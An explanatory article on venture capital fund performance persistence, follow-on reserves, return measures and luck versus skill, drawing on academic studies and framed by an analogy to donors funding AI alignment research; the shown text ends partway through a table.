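# Persistence of venture capital performance and the value of follow-on reserves

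## What do venture funds do, and what are persistence and reserves?

Venture capital is money that professional investors put into young private companies in exchange for shares. They make a profit only if someone later buys those shares for more, usually when a larger company buys the start-up or the start-up lists on a stock exchange. A venture capital firm raises most of the money for a fund from outside backers, invests it over several years, returns the proceeds, and then raises a new fund if its backers are still willing.

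Economists have closely studied performance persistence, which is the tendency of a venture firm whose last fund did well or badly to have a next fund that does the same. Reserves are the part of a fund that the firm holds back to invest again in companies it already partly owns.

Donors who fund AI alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend and to check that they do, face a choice much like a venture fund's decision about reserves. They give first grants to projects whose results nobody can predict. When some of those projects start well, the donors must decide whether to give their next dollar to them or to someone new. Unlike venture funds, though, donors receive no shares, and the work is not sold at the end, so it never gets a price.

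### The life of a fund

An imaginary firm raises a fund of $100 million. The firm is the general partner (GP), which chooses the companies and manages the investments. The pension funds, university endowments and wealthy families that supply the money are limited partners (LPs), and they take no part in day-to-day decisions. According to NVCA (2026), the trade association for American venture capital, a fund typically has a ten-year life, with an option to extend it by one or two years.

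The LPs commit the $100 million at the start, and the GP calls for it in instalments as it finds companies to invest in, mostly over the first three to five years. An LP that fails to pay can forfeit its share of the fund. The GP charges a fee, typically 2% of the committed capital each year, which comes to $20 million over the decade whether or not the investments do well. It also keeps a share of the profit, typically 20%, called carried interest.

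That leaves $80 million for start-ups. The firm writes first cheques of $2 million to 20 companies. Most are raising a seed round, the first sizeable sum a start-up takes from professional investors, and a few are raising a Series A, the larger round that normally comes next. The firm keeps the other $40 million in reserve. As the companies grow, they sell new shares in Series B, C and D rounds, mostly to other investors, and the fund's percentage of each company shrinks.

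A venture fund looks like a poor investment for several years because its investors pay fees and its weak companies fail early, while the strong ones need time to gain value. Even a fund that eventually triples its investors' money shows a loss on paper at first, as NVCA warns newcomers. The industry calls this dip and recovery the J-curve.

The firm raises its next fund before the current one recovers. *Has persistence persisted in private equity?* (Harris, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2023) reports that this usually happens three to five years into the current fund, and often earlier in venture capital. LPs must therefore decide whether to invest in the next fund before they know how the current one will turn out. They can judge only its interim performance, which is mostly the GP's estimate of what unsold shares are worth.

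By year ten, eleven of the imaginary fund's companies have failed or sold for less than the fund paid, returning $7.5 million between them. Eight did respectably and returned $130 million in total. One company returned $150 million, more than the other 19 together. The first $100 million of the $287.5 million total goes to the LPs, repaying everything they put in, including fees. The remaining $187.5 million is profit, of which the GP keeps a fifth, $37.5 million, and the LPs get the other $150 million.

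In practice, funds rarely end on schedule. Start-ups have found it harder to sell or go public in recent years, and fund extensions have become routine. One LP told NVCA that some of its funds were as old as 20 years and still held companies worth keeping.

### A few companies make most of the money

The lopsided result in the example is normal. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, compared what investors put into and got out of every American start-up that raised its first early-stage venture money between 1985 and 2009. About 55% of the companies ended at a loss, and the 6% that returned more than five times the investment produced about half of all the gross returns. The researchers had to guess the sale price of many companies that disappeared quietly, but the result held under a wide range of guesses.

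They also obtained the records of one large, successful firm, where about 60% of investments lost money. According to *Human Capital in Venture Capital* (Jackson and Strebulaev, 2026), about 8% of the firm's investments yielded about 55% of its gross returns.

Profits are even more concentrated among individual investors. Jackson and Strebulaev estimate that 5% of individual American venture capitalists account for about 90% of net profits. That figure doesn't directly measure skill, because when one company in twenty makes half the money, chance alone would put a small group of investors far ahead of the rest.

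### Three measures of a fund's return

Suppose the imaginary fund's LPs pay $60 million at the start for fees and the first investments, and $40 million in year three for further investments in the same companies. They receive $100 million in year seven and $150 million in year ten. A stock index doubles over the decade.

| Year | LPs pay | LPs receive | Stock index | Same sum, grown with the index to year 10 |
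|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $60m | | 100 | $120m paid |
| 3 | $40m | | 125 | $64m paid |
| 7 | | $100m | 160 | $125m received |
| 10 | | $150m | 200 | $150m received |

The investment multiple is the money returned, plus any value the fund still holds, divided by the money invested. The LPs' net multiple, after the GP has taken its fees and its share of the profit, is 250/100, or 2.5. The gross multiple, which divides what the companies returned by what the fund put into them, is much higher at 287.5/80, or about 3.6.

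A multiple takes no account of time. The internal rate of return (IRR) does: it is the yearly interest rate at which a savings account, given the same deposits, could have paid out exactly the same withdrawals. Here it is the r that solves

60 + 40/(1 + r)³ = 100/(1 + r)⁷ + 150/(1 + r)¹⁰

and it comes to about 12.8%. If the $100 million had arrived in year five and everything else had stayed the same, the IRR would be about 15.1% and the multiple would still be 2.5.

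The public market equivalent (PME) shows whether an LP would have done better in an index fund, which neither of these numbers does. It grows every payment and receipt at the index's return to the same final date, then divides the total receipts by the total payments. In the last column of the table, the receipts total $275 million and the payments total $184 million, so the PME is 275/184, or about 1.49. A PME above 1 means the fund beat the index.

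IRR and PME can rank two funds in opposite orders. Kaplan and Schoar (2005), in *Private Equity Performance*, describe a fund that invests $50 million in March 1997 and gets $100 million back three years later. Its IRR is 26%, but the same $50 million in the S&P 500 would have become $103.5 million, so its PME is 0.97. A fund that invested $50 million in March 2000 and got the same amount back in 2003 has an IRR of zero but a PME of 1.69, because the index had fallen so far. Kaplan and Schoar acknowledge that PME makes no allowance for risk, so it overstates the risk-adjusted performance of a fund whose holdings rise and fall more steeply than the market.

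The 1,408 American venture funds studied by Harris and colleagues, which started between 1984 and 2015, had an average net multiple of 2.36, an average IRR of about 16% and an average PME of 1.29. Returns varied greatly by starting year. Funds from 1996 had an average PME of 4.17, while funds from 1999, which invested just before the dot-com crash, averaged 0.75. A firm that raised a fund in 1996 would look much better than one that raised a fund three years later, even if it was no more skilled, so researchers compare a fund only with others of the same starting year, or "vintage".

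### Dilution, pro rata rights and reserves

The fund paid $2 million for shares in the seed round of the company that brought in $150 million. Investors valued the whole company at $20 million, including the new money, so the fund owned 10%.

When the company needs more money, it creates and sells new shares, and existing shareholders who don't buy any end up with a smaller percentage, which is called dilution. Walker (2026), in *VC Startup Fundraising Benchmarks From 1000 Rounds*, reports that software companies in the first half of 2026 sold a median stake of 18% at Series A, raising $14.4 million at a valuation of $80 million, and 12% at Series B, raising $25 million. If the imaginary company raises money on those terms and the fund doesn't buy shares in either round, the fund's 10% stake falls to 8.2% after the Series A (10% × 0.82) and about 7.2% after the Series B (8.2% × 0.88).

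Dilution does not by itself reduce the value of a fund's stake. Before the Series A money arrived, the company was worth $65.6 million and the fund's 10% was worth $6.56 million. Afterwards the fund owns 8.2% of a company worth $80 million, which is also $6.56 million. But the fund gives up part of any later rise in value.

Many funds negotiate a pro rata right, which is a contractual right to buy enough of a new round to keep their percentage of the company steady. A fund that owns 10% would need to buy 10% of each new round to stay at 10%. *Follow-on investment*, a guide from Carta, which sells record-keeping software to start-ups and funds, stresses that the fund is not obliged to buy.

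| Round | Cost of keeping 10% | Stake if the fund buys | Stake if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | $2m (first cheque) | 10% | 10% |
| Series A | $1.44m | 10% | 8.2% |
| Series B | $2.5m | 10% | 7.2% |

The two follow-on investments cost $3.94 million, about twice the first cheque. If a buyer then pays $1.5 billion for the company and there have been no further rounds, the fund collects $150 million instead of about $108 million. The extra $42 million or so is a very good return on $3.94 million, but getting it depends on knowing which company will succeed. In year three, other promising companies in the firm's portfolio were also asking for money, and some of them later failed. Whether reserves pay off across a whole portfolio is an empirical question that one successful investment can't answer.

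Follow-on money usually has to come from the fund that made the first investment. AVC's *Reserves*, a 2017 post by Fred Wilson of the New York firm Union Square Ventures, explains that firms dislike using a new fund to invest in an old fund's companies, and that their agreements with LPs often forbid it. Wilson's firm raises its next fund when it has invested about half of the current one, and keeps the rest for follow-ons. It would probably reserve another $3 million, and at most $6 million, for a company that got $3 million at first. To decide how many companies a fund can afford, the firm simulates the portfolio's future rounds many times and aims for a 95% chance of being able to join them all. In Wilson's view, new managers often make the mistake of investing 70% or 80% of a fund before raising another, and then have nothing left when their best companies sell new shares.

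Reserves can fund what Carta calls "offensive" follow-ons, which help a company that is doing well grow faster, or "defensive" ones, which help a sound company through a difficult period. Only offensive follow-ons are doubling down, meaning that the fund invests more because the early results look good. It can be hard to tell the two kinds apart from outside. According to the AVC post, an inside round, in which only existing investors take part, can mean either that no outsider would invest or that the insiders liked the company so much that they wanted the whole round.

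### Good investors and good projects

Economists measure persistence in venture capital by ranking each fund against others of the same vintage, then checking how the same firm's next fund ranks. In the data of Harris and colleagues, firms whose previous fund finished in the top quarter had a next fund in the top quarter 45.1% of the time, compared with about 25% expected by chance. Because the two funds mostly own different companies, the figure reflects what the firm brings to each new set of start-ups, which might be judgement, useful advice or a reputation that gives it access to deals. It doesn't directly show whether a particular company that has started well will continue to do well.

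To make a decision about reserves, the firm needs to know whether early success in a company predicts later success, whether more money would help, and whether the price is still worth paying. In the example, a tenth of the company cost $2 million at the seed round and would cost $8 million at the Series A, so the company may be much better than it looked at first and still be a worse purchase.

Investor persistence could exist without project persistence. A famous firm could do well in fund after fund because it gets first pick of founders, yet have no idea which of its 20 companies deserves a second cheque. Conversely, a mediocre firm might own companies whose early sales were an excellent guide to their future. The same distinction applies to philanthropy, where donors judge the investor when they choose a grantmaker, and the grantmaker judges the project when it decides whose grant to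 enlarge.

The single firm that Kerr and colleagues studied, which had an excellent record, comes close to the first case. Its partners had scored each company at the time of the first investment, and the correlation between those scores and the eventual return multiple was just 0.1. The companies that did extremely well had started with much the same spread of scores as the ones that flopped. The comparison leaves out the start-ups the firm had liked least and turned away, which makes the low correlation weaker evidence that the partners judged poorly. The scores also predate the firm's work with the companies, so they show how little good investors can foresee at the first cheque, but not how much they learn before the second, which is what the case for reserves depends on.

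## Do top venture firms keep outperforming?

On average, top venture firms do keep outperforming. Economists have found this in several databases that together cover funds from 1980 to the mid-2010s. But the advantage looks much smaller when they rank firms only on the results LPs could see when deciding whether to invest.

### The first evidence, and a flawed database

Kaplan and Schoar used records from Venture Economics, which collected fund results volunteered by GPs and LPs. To avoid relying on GPs' estimates, they kept only funds that had finished or seemed to have finished. That left 577 venture funds and 169 buyout funds, most of which started before 1995. Buyout funds buy control of established companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money.

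Their main test was a regression estimating how much higher a fund's PME tends to be when the same firm's previous fund had a higher one, controlling for the year the fund started. For venture funds the estimate was 0.69, with a standard error of 0.21. So if one firm's last fund had a PME of 1.5 and another's had 1.0, the first firm's next fund would have a PME about 0.35 higher on average. For buyout funds the estimate was only 0.17.

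Shared investments could have produced some of this persistence, because venture firms sometimes invest in one company from two successive funds, and a single big success would then lift both. Kaplan and Schoar therefore compared each fund with the firm's fund before last, which had typically started about six years earlier. For venture and buyout funds together, the estimate fell from 0.54 to 0.39, so shared companies probably explain little of the persistence.

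They also checked whether GPs were hiding their bad funds by looking at 126 funds whose results public pension funds had disclosed. GPs had no say in which results were disclosed, and persistence was stronger among these funds than in the main data.

Good and bad results both persisted. Kaplan and Schoar sorted all the funds, venture and buyout together, into thirds by PME. Of the funds that followed one in the top third, 55% finished in the top third and 11% in the bottom third. After a fund in the bottom third, 44% finished in the bottom third again and 19% rose to the top third.

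Venture Economics turned out to be a poor source. Ruediger Stucke, who later worked with Harris and Kaplan on persistence, reported in 2011 that it had stopped updating its records for many funds. Of 488 buyout funds, 43% showed an unchanged value and no cash flows for at least two years. Kaplan and Schoar had treated a fund as finished if its returns hadn't changed for six quarters, so they could have mistaken an abandoned record for a finished fund. The stale records made funds look worse than they were. Their effect on persistence is harder to guess because it depends on whether records went stale for successive funds from the same firm.

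Kaplan and Schoar themselves thought the pattern might not survive the late 1990s, when much more money came into the industry and the top firms raised their share of the profits.

### Quartiles by final result

Harris and colleagues could test that with better data from Burgiss (now part of the index company MSCI), whose software LPs use to keep their accounts. Burgiss has every payment between these LPs and their funds, so a GP can't hide a fund's poor results by ceasing to report them.

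Harris and colleagues ranked 1,408 American venture funds by PME against others of the same vintage, using values at the end of 2020. Of these funds, 765 have a predecessor in the data, 310 were first-time funds, and 333 were later funds whose predecessor is missing because LPs may not invest in every fund a firm raises.

| Previous fund's final rank | Next fund in top quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Bottom quarter | Number of next funds | Their average PME |
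|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top quarter | 45.1% | 23.6% | 19.0% | 12.2% | 237 | 2.22 |
| Second quarter | 25.5% | 26.4% | 31.0% | 17.1% | 216 | 1.25 |
| Third quarter | 16.6% | 32.1% | 30.5% | 20.9% | 187 | 1.05 |
| Bottom quarter | 10% | 20% | 26% | 44% | 125 | 0.75 |
| None (first-time fund) | 27.1% | 24.8% | 21.0% | 27.1% | 310 | 1.35 |
| Unknown | 14.4% | 26.1% | 28.8% | 30.6% | 333 | 0.95 |

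The top row of the table covers the 237 funds whose predecessor finished in the top quarter. Of those, 107 (45.1%) also finished in the top quarter, and 29 finished in the bottom quarter. If a firm's last result did not help predict its next one, the first four rows would show similar percentages. The fair benchmark for the 45.1% is 27%, the share of all funds with a known predecessor that finished in the top quarter. It is above 25% because these funds did slightly better than the rest.

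A top result raises the chance of another by about two-thirds, but most firms don't repeat it. Bad results are about as persistent as good ones. After a bottom-quarter fund, 44% of next funds were also in the bottom quarter and one in ten reached the top quarter.

LPs in funds that followed a top-quarter fund ended up with more than twice what the stock index would have given them, while those in funds that followed a bottom-quarter fund ended up with a quarter less than the index. The 1990s boom inflates the first figure because average PMEs, unlike quartile ranks, combine good and bad vintages. Among funds that started after 2000, the average PME was 1.86 after a top-quarter fund and 0.80 after a bottom-quarter fund. The share of top-quarter firms whose next fund was also in the top quarter hardly changed, at 44.4%.

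### What LPs can see when they decide

An LP could not have used that table to choose funds, because nobody knows a fund's final rank when the firm raises the next one. Harris and colleagues therefore re-ranked each previous fund using figures from two quarters before the new fund first called for money. The next table compares the two rankings. Each cell gives the share of next funds that finished in the top quarter, followed by their average PME.

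| Previous fund's rank | Final results, all years | At fundraising, all years | Final results, after 2000 | At fundraising, after 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top quarter | 45.1%, 2.22 | 33.5%, 1.81 | 44.4%, 1.86 | 30.4%, 1.37 |
| Second quarter | 25.5%, 1.25 | 28.3%, 1.38 | 22.6%, 1.09 | 24.1%, 1.29 |
| Third quarter | 16.6%, 1.05 | 19.2%, 1.08 | 14.2%, 1.05 | 22.5%, 1.19 |
| Bottom quarter | 10%, 0.75 | 18.3%, 1.01 | 7.8%, 0.80 | 13.3%, 1.05 |

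Most of the apparent gain from picking proven venture firms depended on information that nobody had when investing. Across all funds with a known predecessor that started after 2000, the average PME was 1.27. An LP who backed only top-quarter firms would have averaged 1.86 using the final rankings, a gain of 0.59, but 1.37 using the rankings available at the time, a gain of 0.10.

The remaining persistence is modest but probably real. After 2000, the difference between the top and bottom groups is statistically significant at the 5% level, but a test across all four groups is not.

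The gap exists mainly because a fund's interim performance doesn't reliably predict its final performance. A young venture fund has sold very little, and the recorded value of a company it holds tends to jump when that company sells new shares at a higher price. *Evaluating Persistence in Fund Performance* (Carmean and Akers, 2023), a report from the data company PitchBook, covers venture, private equity and property funds, and funds that invest in other funds. When a firm was about to finish raising its next fund, its previous fund was only 3.5 years old on average. The previous fund's IRR then moved by an average of 13.9 percentage points, up or down, by the end of 2022. Harris and colleagues found that only 54% of the buyout funds that ranked in the top quarter at fundraising finished there, and they report a similar pattern for venture.

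Kaplan and Schoar had been more optimistic about early results, finding a correlation of 0.89 between a fund's IRR after five years and its final IRR. But many venture firms start raising their next fund well before year five. Stale records may also have inflated the correlation, because if Venture Economics stopped updating a fund around year five, its recorded final IRR would be close to its five-year IRR.

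LPs can learn more from data on the individual companies in a fund than from the fund's headline performance figure alone. In *Interim Valuations, Predictability, and Outcomes in Private Equity*, Ercan, Kaplan and Strebulaev (2025) studied GPs' reported valuations of American venture and buyout investments. Investments that had gone a long time without a change in valuation, or that the GP had often marked down, tended to do worse afterwards. Combined with the returns so far, these signs helped predict very good and very bad outcomes as early as the first year. The finding is about companies and is little evidence of whether good firms stay good, but it suggests that early information about a company can be useful even when a fund's overall rank is unreliable.

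Firms also choose when to raise money, and they avoid doing it when their current fund looks bad. Only 82 of the 765 previous funds ranked in the bottom quarter when the firm raised its next fund, but 125 eventually finished there. Some weak firms therefore raise money from LPs while their record still looks respectable, which makes a good interim rank less informative.

Early success may also change what a firm does next. Maxwell reports in *Strategic Capital Deployment in Private Equity* that private equity funds with early winners raise their next fund sooner, and that their later investments are concentrated in fewer industries, take longer to sell and earn lower returns. If venture funds behave the same way, some of the fading comes from firms' own decisions and would occur even if every interim valuation were accurate.

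### How much weaker is persistence since 2000?

The fall from 38.8% before 2001 to 30.4% afterwards, both measured at fundraising, looks like a clear decline. It may owe something to the use of quartiles. Carmean and Akers object that the cut-offs are arbitrary and discard information: a fund that barely reaches the top quarter counts the same as one that returns ten times its investors' money. A regression keeps the size of each success. The one that Harris and colleagues ran on venture funds, again with PMEs at fundraising, comes to

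log(next fund's PME) = 0.345 × log(previous fund's PME) + vintage effects + noise

This means that if one firm's previous fund had a PME 10% higher than another's, its next fund would have a PME about 3.3% higher on average. The estimate was 0.349 for funds that started after 2000, almost the same as the 0.342 for earlier funds. But the later estimate has a standard error of 0.127, so persistence could have risen or fallen considerably. The regression therefore doesn't rule out a decline, but it makes one less certain than the quartile figures suggest.

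Harris and colleagues also looked at the fund before last, as Kaplan and Schoar had done. That fund is older, so more of its value is settled by the time an LP has to decide, and it is less likely to share companies with the new one. The estimate was 0.229 for all years and 0.186 after 2000, both statistically significant. Venture firms' performance therefore seems to persist for reasons beyond one lucky company, although these regressions can't separate skill from reputation or access.

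### First-time funds

First-time funds have no record for LPs to judge. Kaplan and Schoar found that their PMEs were about 0.10 lower than those of other funds. But Harris and colleagues found that after 2000, the 156 first-time venture funds had an average PME of 1.45, compared with 1.37 for funds whose predecessor ranked in the top quarter at fundraising. The difference is not statistically significant, but it doesn't support refusing to back a firm because it has no record.

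New firms are not clearly the safer choice, either. Of the first-time funds after 2000, 29.5% finished in the top quarter and 30.8% in the bottom. Their average IRR was 12.8%, against 17.4% for funds that followed a top-quarter fund. Their average PME was high despite so many poor results, probably because a few very large successes pulled it up.

Many of these first-time funds may not have been run by newcomers. Harris and colleagues suggest that experienced investors started some of them after leaving established firms, and brought their track records and contacts with them. They also count a firm's first fund in any new line of business as a first-time fund, so a few belong to established firms.

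### Why buyout funds look different

Buyout firms show some persistence when their earlier funds are judged by final results. Of the firms with a top-quarter fund, 35.4% followed it with another. The persistence disappears when the earlier fund is judged by its results at the time the firm was raising the next one. After 2000, a buyout fund had a 24.0% chance of finishing in the top quarter if the previous fund was in the top quarter at that point, and a 23.1% chance if it was in the bottom quarter. The average PMEs for these two groups were 1.17 and 1.18. The regression estimate of persistence across all years is slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero.

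Harris and colleagues don't know why the two industries diverged. They suggest that buyout firms learned from each other, while the skills and networks behind good venture investing are harder to copy. They also suggest that venture firms have been more careful about growing. There is some evidence that growth hurt venture firms in the dot-com years, though Harris and colleagues call it weak. Before 2001, a venture firm that more than doubled the size of its fund had a PME roughly 38% lower than one whose fund grew by less than half, after allowing for vintage and past performance. They find no such effect after 2000.

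The contrast matters because studies of "private equity" often cover both industries. Clark (2026), in *EDHEC: Picking winners in private equity*, reports that managers with a strong record of persistent outperformance had odds of two to one of outperforming again, while those with a weak record had odds of one to two. The difference is large, but the figures are for private equity in general, so they don't show how much of the effect comes from venture.

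### Missing firms and unsold companies

The quartile tables leave out firms that never raised another fund. Each quartile of a vintage holds about the same number of funds, but 237 top-quartile funds have a successor in the data, compared with only 125 bottom-quartile funds. Either the weakest firms closed or the LPs in the data declined to back them again. The missing funds would probably have done badly, and if so, the tables understate how persistent poor performance is.

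The 333 funds with an unknown predecessor did much worse than the others, with an average PME of 0.95. True persistence is stronger than the tables show if most of their predecessors also did poorly, and weaker if most did well.

Many of the results also weren't final, which is a bigger problem. At the end of 2020, unsold companies made up about half the value of venture funds from 2010 and 87% of the value of funds from 2015. Harris and colleagues got similar results when they left out vintages after 2012, but even that smaller sample relied heavily on estimates for its later years.

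Those estimates can change a lot. In an earlier version of the study, with values to June 2019, Harris and colleagues reported an average venture PME of 1.22 and an average multiple of 2.11. Eighteen months later, with some funds added, the figures were 1.29 and 2.36. But the share of top-quarter firms that repeated stayed at about 45%. A rise or fall that affects all firms about equally doesn't change their rankings.

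### Did persistence survive the fall after 2021?

The fall in start-up valuations after 2021 was a harder test of persistence because it did not affect everyone equally. The PitchBook report is the most useful early evidence because Carmean and Akers used values from the end of 2022 and only included funds that were at least eight years old by then. They found weak but statistically significant persistence in venture capital.

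In one study that ranked firms on what limited partners could have known at fundraising, 20 of 48 top-quarter funds (41.7%) came from top-quarter firms, compared with the 12 expected by chance. The next funds of top-quarter firms had IRRs about 1.7 percentage points higher than those of middling firms and about 4.6 points higher than those of bottom-quarter firms.

The match was weaker with the latest values, at 34.8%, which reverses the pattern in the data of Harris and colleagues. The two PitchBook figures aren't quite comparable, because the first comes from a much smaller sample and averages up to five of a firm's previous funds, some of them nearly complete, while the second uses just one. An average over several old funds may be a better guide than one fund, even when that fund's result is known.

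Swedroe's *Predicting Outperformance in Private Assets* summarises a June 2025 paper by Lloyd Han, Sean Klein, German Ramirez and Rebecca Yuan, who also found strong persistence in venture capital. They used records from the data company Preqin for 1985 to 2024. They concluded that the returns of funds still in progress are unreliable predictors, and that LPs should give most weight to funds that have already paid out most of their money.

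Persistence among older venture firms therefore seems to have survived the fall. We don't yet know whether it holds for firms that raised funds at the height of the boom, because those funds have sold so few of their investments. By mid-2025 venture appeared to have found what MSCI called "even footing". The American venture index in Cambridge Associates' *US PE/VC Benchmark Commentary* returned 21.1% in 2025, its best year since 2021, and younger funds did better than older ones. But MSCI (2026) attributes part of the recovery to better sentiment about the value of late-stage companies, and reports that payments to investors across private markets stayed well below normal.

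The rankings of the newest funds are provisional. In Carta's *VC Fund Performance*, which covers the first quarter of 2026, a fund needed an IRR above 20% to be in the top tenth of any vintage from 2017 to 2024 except 2021. An IRR of 15.5% was enough for the top quarter in each of those years. Most of the gains behind these figures are unrealized, and if earlier vintages are any guide, many of the funds now in the top quarter will not finish there.

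## How much of a good track record is luck?

Persistence shows that venture results aren't pure chance, but an LP judging one firm's record also needs to know how much of it an average firm could have achieved with good luck. *Skill and Luck in Private Equity Performance* (Korteweg and Sørensen, 2017) studied 1,924 funds started between 1969 and 2001, including 842 venture funds. It used only funds that had sold all their investments, so its results don't depend on GPs' estimates of value. It found large, lasting differences between firms, but also that venture firms' records are so noisy that LPs can rarely tell which firms are good.

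### How to measure differences without knowing who is good

Korteweg and Sørensen explain how both findings can hold with an imaginary group of 60 firms. Each firm makes two investments, and half of the 120 investments succeed. If every firm had the same 50% chance each time, about 15 firms would have two successes, 30 would have one and 15 would have none. Suppose the actual split is 20, 20 and 20. That is too many firms at the extremes, so some firms must have better odds than others. (With only 60 firms it could still be a fluke, but with 60 million it couldn't.)

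We would see an even split if the firms' true chances of success were spread evenly between 0% and 100%. In that case, an investor who picks a firm with two successes in two attempts has a 75% chance of success next time. An investor who knew each firm's true chance and picked from the best third would have an 83% chance. Of the firms with two successes in two attempts, 30% are not in the best third.

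With many firms, two results per firm are therefore enough to measure how much firms differ, but not to identify the best ones.

### Three parts of a fund's return

For real funds, Korteweg and Sørensen use this model:

ten-year return = average for the starting year + 10 × firm effect + ten yearly shocks + single-fund luck

The return is on a logarithmic scale, so a fund with an IRR of 20% scores 10 × ln(1.2), or about 1.82. The firm effect is a fixed amount that a firm adds to or subtracts from the average return in every year of every fund it runs. A yearly shock affects all the funds the firm is running that year. Single-fund luck is the rest of the fund's return.

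To separate the parts, they compare pairs of funds from the same firm. If two funds overlap for N years, the covariance of their returns, which measures how far they move together, is

100 × variance of the firm effect + N × variance of the yearly shocks

Only the firm effect can make two of a firm's funds perform alike if they never overlap. If funds that overlap for eight years are more alike than funds that overlap for two, the extra similarity comes from the yearly shocks they share. The remaining variation is luck specific to each fund.

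| Source of variation in returns | Venture funds | Buyout funds |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting firm effect | 5% | 14% |
| Yearly shocks | 6% | 19% |
| Single-fund luck | 89% | 67% |

The firm effect isn't a direct measure of skill, because the data contain only returns after fees. It would also include any lasting advantage a firm gets from its reputation.

### Why overlapping funds look persistent

Suppose all venture firms are equally skilled. One firm raises two funds, in 1992 and 1996, and fills both with internet companies. Each fund lasts ten years, so they overlap from 1996 to 2001, and the dot-com boom raises the returns of both. An economist who compares the two funds sees two good results in a row. But the firm's 2006 fund doesn't overlap with either and gets no help from the boom.

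Successive funds can perform similarly because they overlap in time and are exposed to the same shocks, which Korteweg and Sørensen call spurious persistence. Successive funds in their data overlapped by about six years on average. They estimate that shared shocks account for 44% of the covariance between such funds' returns, averaged across fund types and versions of the model. For venture funds, the share is 42% if the model adjusts for starting year and 62% if it doesn't.

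An ordinary regression supports the same conclusion. Across venture and buyout funds, an IRR one percentage point higher in one fund predicted an IRR 0.16 points higher in the next. Among the 207 funds that didn't overlap with the earlier fund, the figure was 0.065, with a standard error of 0.090, so there was no clear persistence, but the sample is too small to rule it out. The evidence for the yearly shocks isn't solid either, since in many versions of the model a formal test doesn't show that they are needed.

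Shared market and industry conditions weaken Kaplan and Schoar's comparison of each fund with the firm's fund before last. Those funds typically started six years apart, so two ten-year funds would still overlap for four years in the same market. If a firm favors one industry, that industry's ups and downs will affect both funds.

### Large differences, noisy records

After removing the effect of overlap, Korteweg and Sørensen still find that a firm at the 75th percentile has an expected return 7 to 8 percentage points a year higher than a firm at the 25th. A firm's expected return is what it would average over a very large number of funds. For venture alone, the estimated gap is 6.6 points, or 7.4 after adjusting for starting year. The adjusted venture gap between the middle of the top quarter and the middle of the bottom quarter is 12.7 points.

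A gap of that size would be worth a great deal over ten years, but it explains only 5% of the variation in venture returns because luck has a much larger effect. Venture firms' expected annual returns have a standard deviation (roughly, a typical distance from the average) of 5.5 percentage points, while the annual returns of different funds run by one firm have a standard deviation of about 24 points.

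Venture firms differ from one another about as much as buyout firms do, but the variance of single-fund luck is 3.6 times as large in venture. A venture fund's result can depend on whether it owns one enormously successful company, and most funds don't. The average venture fund in the data had an IRR of 17.7%, but the median was only 8.6%. The standard deviation of IRRs was 55 percentage points in venture and 19 in buyouts.

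### How many funds would an LP need to see?

In an early draft, Korteweg and Sørensen (2014) wrote that an LP would need to see "on the order of 25 to 50 past funds" to identify a top-quartile venture firm with reasonable certainty. The published version changes this to "25 or more".

According to the published estimates, a venture firm whose average return over five funds is in the top quarter has a 37% chance that its expected return is in the top quarter too, compared with 25% for a firm picked at random. For buyout firms the figure is 47%. Even after 50 funds, the chance for a venture firm would be only 53%, and no firm has run close to that many. About 95% of the venture firms in the data had run five or fewer funds, and the median firm had run one.

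These percentages aren't comparable with the 45.1% of top-quarter firms that repeated in the data of Harris and colleagues. That figure measures how the next fund actually ranked, including the effects of luck and overlap between funds, while Korteweg and Sørensen estimate the quality of the firm. Their calculation is also a best case for the LP because it assumes that a firm's quality never changes, even if its best partners leave, and that its past funds didn't overlap.

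### How much weight does a record deserve?

A simple formula shows how quickly an LP can learn from a record. Suppose that skill varies between firms with a standard deviation of 1, that the luck in a single fund has a standard deviation of 3, and that both follow a bell curve. Luck partly cancels out over several funds, so the variance of the luck in an average of n funds is 9/n, while the variance of skill stays at 1. Skill then accounts for

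1/(1 + 9/n) = n/(n + 9)

of the variation in n-fund records. The best estimate of a firm's skill is that fraction of its average lead over its peers. The record deserves a weight of 10% after one fund, 50% after nine and 80% after 36.

If a new firm's only fund has beaten others of its vintage by 30 percentage points a year, which about one fund in 35 would do, the best estimate is that the firm is 3 points a year better than average and that the other 27 points were luck. There is a 47% chance that the firm belongs in the top quarter of firms, and a 26% chance that it is worse than average.

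Now suppose the firm's second fund is average. The firm's mean lead across the two funds falls to 15 points, the weight on that mean rises to 2/11, and the estimate falls from 3 points to 2.7. An LP who drops the firm over one mediocre fund is therefore overreacting, as was one who rushed to invest after the first.

The 3 points are a forecast for the firm's next fund, not for the companies in its first one.

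The estimates that Korteweg and Sørensen published can go into the same formula in place of the 9:

| Past funds | Worked example | Venture, using IRRs | Venture, using multiples | Buyout, using IRRs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 15% | 14% |
| 5 | 36% | 21% | 48% | 45% |
| 9 | 50% | 32% | 62% | 59% |
| 36 | 80% | 66% | 87% | 85% |

Venture records look much more informative when performance is measured by investment multiples. Some of the noise in the main results probably comes from how Korteweg and Sørensen converted IRRs into ten-year returns. A fund that doubled its money in a year and then closed would have an IRR of 100%, which compounds to a thousandfold return over ten years. They acknowledge that quick payouts can distort IRRs. Venture is still the noisiest fund type when measured by multiples, but "25 or more" funds shouldn't be treated as a precise threshold.

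The weight that one fund's record deserves also depends on the kind of venture fund. Using IRRs, it is about 11% for funds smaller than the median and 5% for larger ones. It is 2% for specialists in early-stage companies and 14% for late-stage specialists. The weight also fell from 11% before 1997 to 4% afterwards. These figures are rough, and the early-stage one rests on just 177 funds, but they suggest that records are least informative for firms that invest earliest.

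### When the best results say least about skill

If luck followed a bell curve, every result would get the same weight, so a lead of 60 points would justify twice the estimate that a lead of 30 would. Venture returns are too lopsided for a single bell curve, and Korteweg and Sørensen had to combine three to fit them. If luck had the same variance but followed a single bell curve, the 37% chance after five funds would be roughly 42% to 46%.

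Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection is Worse*, use a model that makes the problem easy to see. Half of all firms are skilled and score 1, half are unskilled and score 0, and luck is added to the score. They compare bell-curve luck, with a standard deviation of 1, with luck from a distribution that has very long tails, so that enormous values turn up now and then. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a firm with a particular result is skilled:

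| Firm's result | Bell-curve luck | Long-tailed luck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 67% |
| 2 | 82% | 71% |
| 5 | 99% | 60% |
| 20 | Almost 100% | 53% |

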